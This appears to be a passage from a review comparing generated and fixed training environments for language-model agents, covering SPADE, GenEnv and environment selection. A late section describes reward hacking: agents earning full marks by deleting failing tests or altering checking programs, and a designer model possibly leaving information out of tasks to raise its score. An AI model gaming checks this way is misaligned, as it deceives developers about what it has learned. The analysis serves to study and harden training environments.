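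The omission matters because almost any training may improve an untrained model's score. Li and colleagues measured 87.8% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B-Base before any training, while Dineen and colleagues, using different test settings, measured 63.5%. Five ordinary R-Zero cycles raised the lower score to 85.2%, still below what Li and colleagues measured for the untrained model. Much of that gain could come from learning to present answers in the expected form, which a few hundred problems from a dataset might teach just as well.

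The evidence that generating problems beats using a fixed source for the same amount of training therefore comes from programmed generators. Faro and colleagues matched the number of attempts, and Zeng and colleagues matched the training setup and number of steps when comparing with DeepMath-103K. A program guaranteed correct answers in both cases. A similar test of self-written problems would have to count the proposer's training and the solver's attempts at rejected problems, and give a model trained on MATH or GSM8K the same total.

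## Tool-using language-model agents: synthetic environments or a fixed pool

A tool-using agent works towards a goal over many steps, and each step can change what it has to deal with next, whereas a maths problem requires only one answer. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel her most recent order. The agent has to look up her account, find the order number, call the shop's cancellation function and check that the call worked. A level for this task is often a complete program. It needs the functions the agent can call (its tools), a database that they read and change, the customer's instructions and a check for success.

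Levels that are programs have no natural number of dimensions, because an edit can change one line or the whole program. The earlier calculation of how often a random draw is useful therefore doesn't apply. Random text would almost never run as a program, so the generator must be able to write sensible ones, and in practice it is a language model. The alternative is to choose from a pool of existing environments.

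### SPADE: environments written as code

*SPADE* (August 2026) describes a method of the same name in which one language model uses the same weights to act as both designer and agent. The designer is a learned generator that writes environments, and the agent is the student.

1. The designer receives a document from a collection of 15,000, along with earlier environments that had high regret, and writes a new environment as a Python program.
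2. A script starts the program and tries a few actions. The teacher discards programs that crash.
3. The designer reads the code and writes a short hint, which may explain the key idea but not give the answer.
4. The agent plays the environment 64 times without the hint, over four rounds of training, and 16 times with it.
5. The agent learns from its rewards in the attempts without the hint, and the designer learns from the environment's score.

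The score is based on an estimate of regret. If r̄(e) is the agent's average return in environment e and r̄(e|h) its average with hint h, the estimate is:

$$\text{Regret}(e) \approx \bar{r}(e \mid h) - \bar{r}(e)$$

The agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. In one environment, where the agent had to adjust audio settings, the average return was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. Like exact regret, the estimate is zero for tasks that the agent has mastered or that are impossible.

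The paper proves that at equilibrium the agent acts optimally in every valid environment. The proof assumes that any agent given the hint does as well as possible, but this was far from true in practice. With the two smaller models, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches, partly because hints could mislead the agent.

The proof also treats the hints as fixed. A designer that writes both the task and the hint could raise its score by leaving useful information out of the task. During training, the share of physics environments that displayed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the environments became harder, but leaving out the formula would also make a hint more valuable.

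Regret makes up only part of the designer's reward. If p is the agent's success rate without the hint, the published settings imply:

$$R = 0.6\,B(p) + 0.4\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\text{Regret})}{0.15}\right)$$

B is 1 when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and falls to 0 at 0.15 and 0.85. An environment that the agent never solves alone but always solves with the hint has a regret of 1 and gives the designer a reward of 0.4. An environment that the agent solves 50% of the time alone and 65% of the time with the hint has a regret of 0.15 but gives the full reward of 1. The reward therefore trains the designer mostly to produce environments of intermediate difficulty, as a learnability reward would, and much less to produce environments with high regret.

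### Comparing SPADE with fixed pools

In the main experiments, the researchers trained agents on text-based games and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and procedurally generated puzzles. They compared SPADE with two fixed sources of environments: a pool of games that the same model wrote before training, and the hand-written set of programs from *RLVE*, with its adaptive difficulty. Training ran for 400 iterations with every method.

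| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Self-written fixed pool | RLVE programs | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over the RLVE programs was less than 2 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the largest. The smaller models did better on both mathematics competitions with the RLVE programs than with SPADE. Training the largest model on the RLVE programs lowered its competition scores, which accounts for part of SPADE's bigger lead. SPADE's gains came mainly on the puzzles, where the largest model improved by an average of 13.2 points, compared with 2.9 on the other four benchmarks.

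The number of iterations was equal, but SPADE used more computation. It needs 16 extra attempts with the hint for every 64 without it, and the model also has to write the environments.

The researchers then removed parts of the method, using the largest model:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.3 |
| Simpler score, without hints | 55.9 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
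| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

The last version kept writing new environments but ended almost 10 points below the untrained model and 11 points below the model trained on the self-written fixed pool. Constantly adding new environments can therefore be worse than using a fixed pool if nothing guides the designer. This version also lacked the memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the designer.

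The documents kept the environments varied. By one measure of diversity, 100 environments from the full method were as varied as 68 completely different ones, compared with 4 for the version without documents. That version once generated the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Even with the full method, only about a third of the environments late in training had success rates between 20% and 80%.

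These experiments favour SPADE over the fixed pools that the researchers tried, but they don't include a fixed pool of SPADE's own environments. SPADE produced thousands of environments during training, and a teacher could store them, choose among them by learnability and train a fresh model on them. If that model did as well as one trained with SPADE, the benefit would come from having good environments, and there would be no need to write new ones for each model.

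For tool use, the designer wrote simulated services with a database, along with three to five instructions that the agent received one at a time. The agent earned the reward only if it completed all of them. Three benchmarks tested whether the agent called the right tools over several steps. With the largest model, the average score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench.

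The researchers compared SPADE with the untrained model and with other systems' published scores, which came from different starting models and sometimes different versions of the benchmarks. They did not train a model on a fixed pool of tool-use environments, so the tool-use results show that generated environments can help, but not that they help more than a fixed pool.

### GenEnv: tasks with target answers

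In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to create tasks. This model, which they call an environment simulator, writes a complete task, including a target answer or tool call, rather than responding to each action as a website or database would. The agent is rewarded for a tool call only if it matches the target exactly, while a free-text answer is rewarded by its similarity to the target, on a scale from 0 to 1.

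The simulator learns to write tasks that the agent solves about half the time. If p̂ is the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks, the simulator's reward is:

$$R_{\text{env}} = e^{-\beta(\hat{p}-0.5)^2}$$

The constant β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from 0.5. Since p(1−p) = 0.25 − (p−0.5)², this reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability.

Guo and colleagues prove that the measured success rates eventually rank tasks correctly, but the guarantee needs many attempts. Let Δ be the distance of a task's true success rate from 0.5. With n attempts at each of two tasks, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most:

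$$4\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2 n\right)$$

For tasks with success rates of 0.5 and 0.9, bringing this bound below 5% takes 124 attempts at each. With eight attempts at each, the bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing, although mistakes would be much rarer than the bound allows.

During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks started at 14% and settled between about 40% and 60%. The early rise may have come more from the agent's learning than from the simulator's, because the simulator learned only from batches with success rates between 40% and 60%, and there were probably few of those at first.

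An agent with 7 billion parameters raised its average score across five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. Its score rose from 14.2 to 54.5 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and from 7.0 to 41.8 on part of BFCL. However, Guo and colleagues scored ALFWorld one step at a time and BFCL one turn at a time, so the scores don't show how well the agent completes long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish only about 35% of ten-step tasks, if the errors are independent.

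The controls are more useful for comparing sources of tasks. On a validation set from BFCL, GenEnv scored 12.3% higher than a version that kept writing new tasks without training the simulator, so adjusting the difficulty helped. GenEnv also beat a version with a single batch of tasks written in advance.

GenEnv scored 0.458, compared with 0.438 for training on a fixed set of tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Guo and colleagues report that the Gemini set was 3.3 times as large, but their count seems to leave out the tasks that GenEnv generated during training. The difference in scores is also small. They did not test selecting Gemini tasks by difficulty, so it is unclear whether GenEnv scored higher because its tasks were better or because the agent received them at the right time in training.

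SPADE and GenEnv also differ in where the reward comes from. A program can track a database and accept any sequence of actions that cancels the right order. An agent scored against a target answer may fail because it used a different but equally good sequence, or because the target is wrong. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off between the reliability of coded environments and the flexibility of neural-network simulations.

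### Letting the model change 24 settings

A teacher can also keep a hand-written generator and change only its settings. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026), the model in training chooses these settings. Its task is to plan routes for several players on a grid so that they don't collide or fall into holes. For each of eight map sizes, three settings control the share of training problems that use that size, the share of cells with holes and the share of problems in which a player has to wait. The model trains on 4,000 two-player problems, receives a summary of its failures and chooses all 24 settings for the next stage.

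The table shows the percentage of test problems with a valid solution. The tests had more players than the training problems.

| Who chooses the settings | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, one random configuration throughout | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Untrained copy of the model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| Model in training, with full details of the learning algorithm | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

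The model in training chose better settings than its untrained copy. The untrained copy at first put its whole budget into the four smallest map sizes. The model in training spread its budget across all sizes but gave the largest maps only 5% of the problems, then 3%, because it rarely solved problems on those maps. Chen and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's ability to identify its own weaknesses.

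The results also depended on what information the model received. When it had full details of the learning algorithm, its choices led to worse results than the random configuration. It also did worse when it had its own earlier summary, because it followed the summary instead of the new failure counts. In the best version, the model received information on how far training had progressed and changed only the settings for map sizes where the failures pointed to a problem.

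The evidence that redesign works better than simpler methods is weak, because the only fixed baseline is one random configuration. An even mixture of map sizes, or a rule like the one in *RLVE* that raises the difficulty once the model succeeds, might have done as well. Chen and colleagues also chose among six versions of the designer's instructions by their results on the test problems, which probably makes the final scores higher than they would be on new tests. The paper describes the 4-billion-parameter model as a better designer than much larger commercial models, but its tables compare only how well the models solve the problems.

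### Choosing 30 environment types from a pool

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues collected 200 types of environment that the agent sees as images, such as mazes, board games and Sudoku. They held out 30 types for testing and trained on some or all of the other 170. Each type can produce new puzzles, so they selected types rather than individual levels.

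They first recorded 40 attempts at each type and had GPT-5 break them down into abilities, such as finding a target or planning a path. Their method, Ability-aware Environment Selection (AES), then adds types one at a time. For a candidate type e and the set S chosen so far, the gain is:

$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{NewCoverage}(e,S) - \text{Redundancy}(e,S) - \text{Conflict}(e,S)$$

$$\text{Conflict}(e,S) = \max_{e' \in S} \max\big(0,\, -\cos(g_e, g_{e'})\big)$$

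New coverage counts abilities that no chosen type requires yet, with more weight on essential ones. Redundancy is a type's similarity to the closest type already chosen. The vector g is the direction in which training on a type would change the model's weights. If two types push the weights in opposite directions, the cosine between their g vectors is negative and the conflict is positive. The method covered all 72 essential abilities with 30 types.

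Zhu and colleagues start training with text that describes the image, the state of the game and the rules, then remove this text in stages. Within each stage, the puzzles get larger as the agent succeeds. For the held-out types, the table gives success rates on single-turn tasks and normalised returns on multi-turn tasks.

| Training types | 4 billion, single turn | 4 billion, several turns | 8 billion, single turn | 8 billion, several turns |
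|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 by AES | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 by AES, ordered | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

Better selection beat adding more environments here. All versions used 7,680 training samples, which gave about 45 samples per puzzle type when training on all 170 types and 256 when training on 30. To check whether this explained the difference, Zhu and colleagues also trained on all 170 types with 256 samples each, about 5.7 times as much data in total. The smaller model then scored 20.5 on single-turn tasks, almost the same as the 21.0 with AES. On longer tasks it scored 9.8, still below the 12.2 with AES. Most of AES's single-turn lead therefore came from more practice on each type, while its lead on longer tasks depended less on the number of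 samples per type.

The choice of 30 mattered too. Without the penalty for conflict, the score on longer tasks fell to 6.8, below the untrained model's score. The set chosen with the 4-billion-parameter model also worked for a model from a different family.

In another experiment with 256 samples per type, success on held-out types peaked at 36.4% with 60 training types and fell to 23.6% with 160, which supports the claim that more types can hurt. But AES did not choose those 60 types, and 36.4% is much higher than its score on what should be the same held-out types. The two experiments probably measured success differently, so only comparisons within each one are reliable.

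The harm from adding types may be specific to images. Zhu and colleagues gave the agent six environments first as text and then as images. Compared with training on each environment separately, training on all six together lowered the average success rate from 70.4% to 69.5% with text and from 48.4% to 43.2% with images. This may explain why adding programs steadily improved results in *RLVE*, which used text. Zhu and colleagues did not generate any new types, so their study doesn't show whether a good selection would beat a generator that adapts to the agent.

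### Learning the synthetic environment instead of the task

An agent can earn high rewards in a synthetic environment without learning the intended task, most directly when the check that scores its work is faulty. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited five benchmarks for command-line agents and found exploitable checks in many tasks. For example, an agent can get full marks by deleting failing tests or altering the checking program. A fixed pool does not avoid this problem, but developers can inspect and repair it before training starts.

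With a generator, the checks change all the time. SPADE's instructions to its designer list common faults in tool-use environments:

- **The check passes before the agent acts.** It requires at least five monitors in stock when the shop already has eight.
- **The check can never pass.** It looks for a word in a list that contains records, so it finds nothing even after the agent has placed the right order.
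- **The agent cannot know what the check requires.** The customer asks for a visit "next week", but the check accepts only dates after a threshold that the agent never sees.

SPADE runs the checks on the starting state and has a language model look for impossible or already completed steps. The designer's reward also discourages environments that the agent always or never solves. It doesn't discourage environments where success depends on luck, such as guessing a hidden date, if the agent succeeds about half the time.

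When a simulator supplies the target answers, the agent may also learn patterns specific to that simulator. If the simulator always looks up a customer before checking an order, an agent rewarded for matching the simulator's tool calls will learn to do the same, even when the lookup isn't needed. A similarity score also rewards copying the simulator's wording. Guo and colleagues saw no sign of either problem in their training curves, and the agent improved on outside benchmarks. But they did not test the agent with a different simulator, or with a program that accepts any correct solution.

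Familiarity with a benchmark's format can also look like general skill. On GenEnv's version of BFCL, an untrained model with 405 billion parameters scored 5.5, while the trained 7-billion-parameter agent scored 41.8. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at using tools, so much of the gap probably comes from learning the test's answer format. SPADE's largest tool-use gain was 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks most resemble the generated environments. Its smallest was 3.6 points on τ²-bench. The designer was given no benchmark tasks, but its instructions described the same kind of task.

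Testing on held-out environments from the same generator catches only some of these problems. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) sets out a stricter test for synthetic websites, in which the 75 test sites share no page templates or task constraints with the 350 training sites. This test would reveal an agent that had memorised page layouts, but it could still miss habits that work on every site the generator produces.

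*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), a study of alignment training on older Claude models, showed how much the source of a test can matter. Training directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model on a less similar task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The study did not compare generating environments with selecting them, so it is not evidence for either approach.
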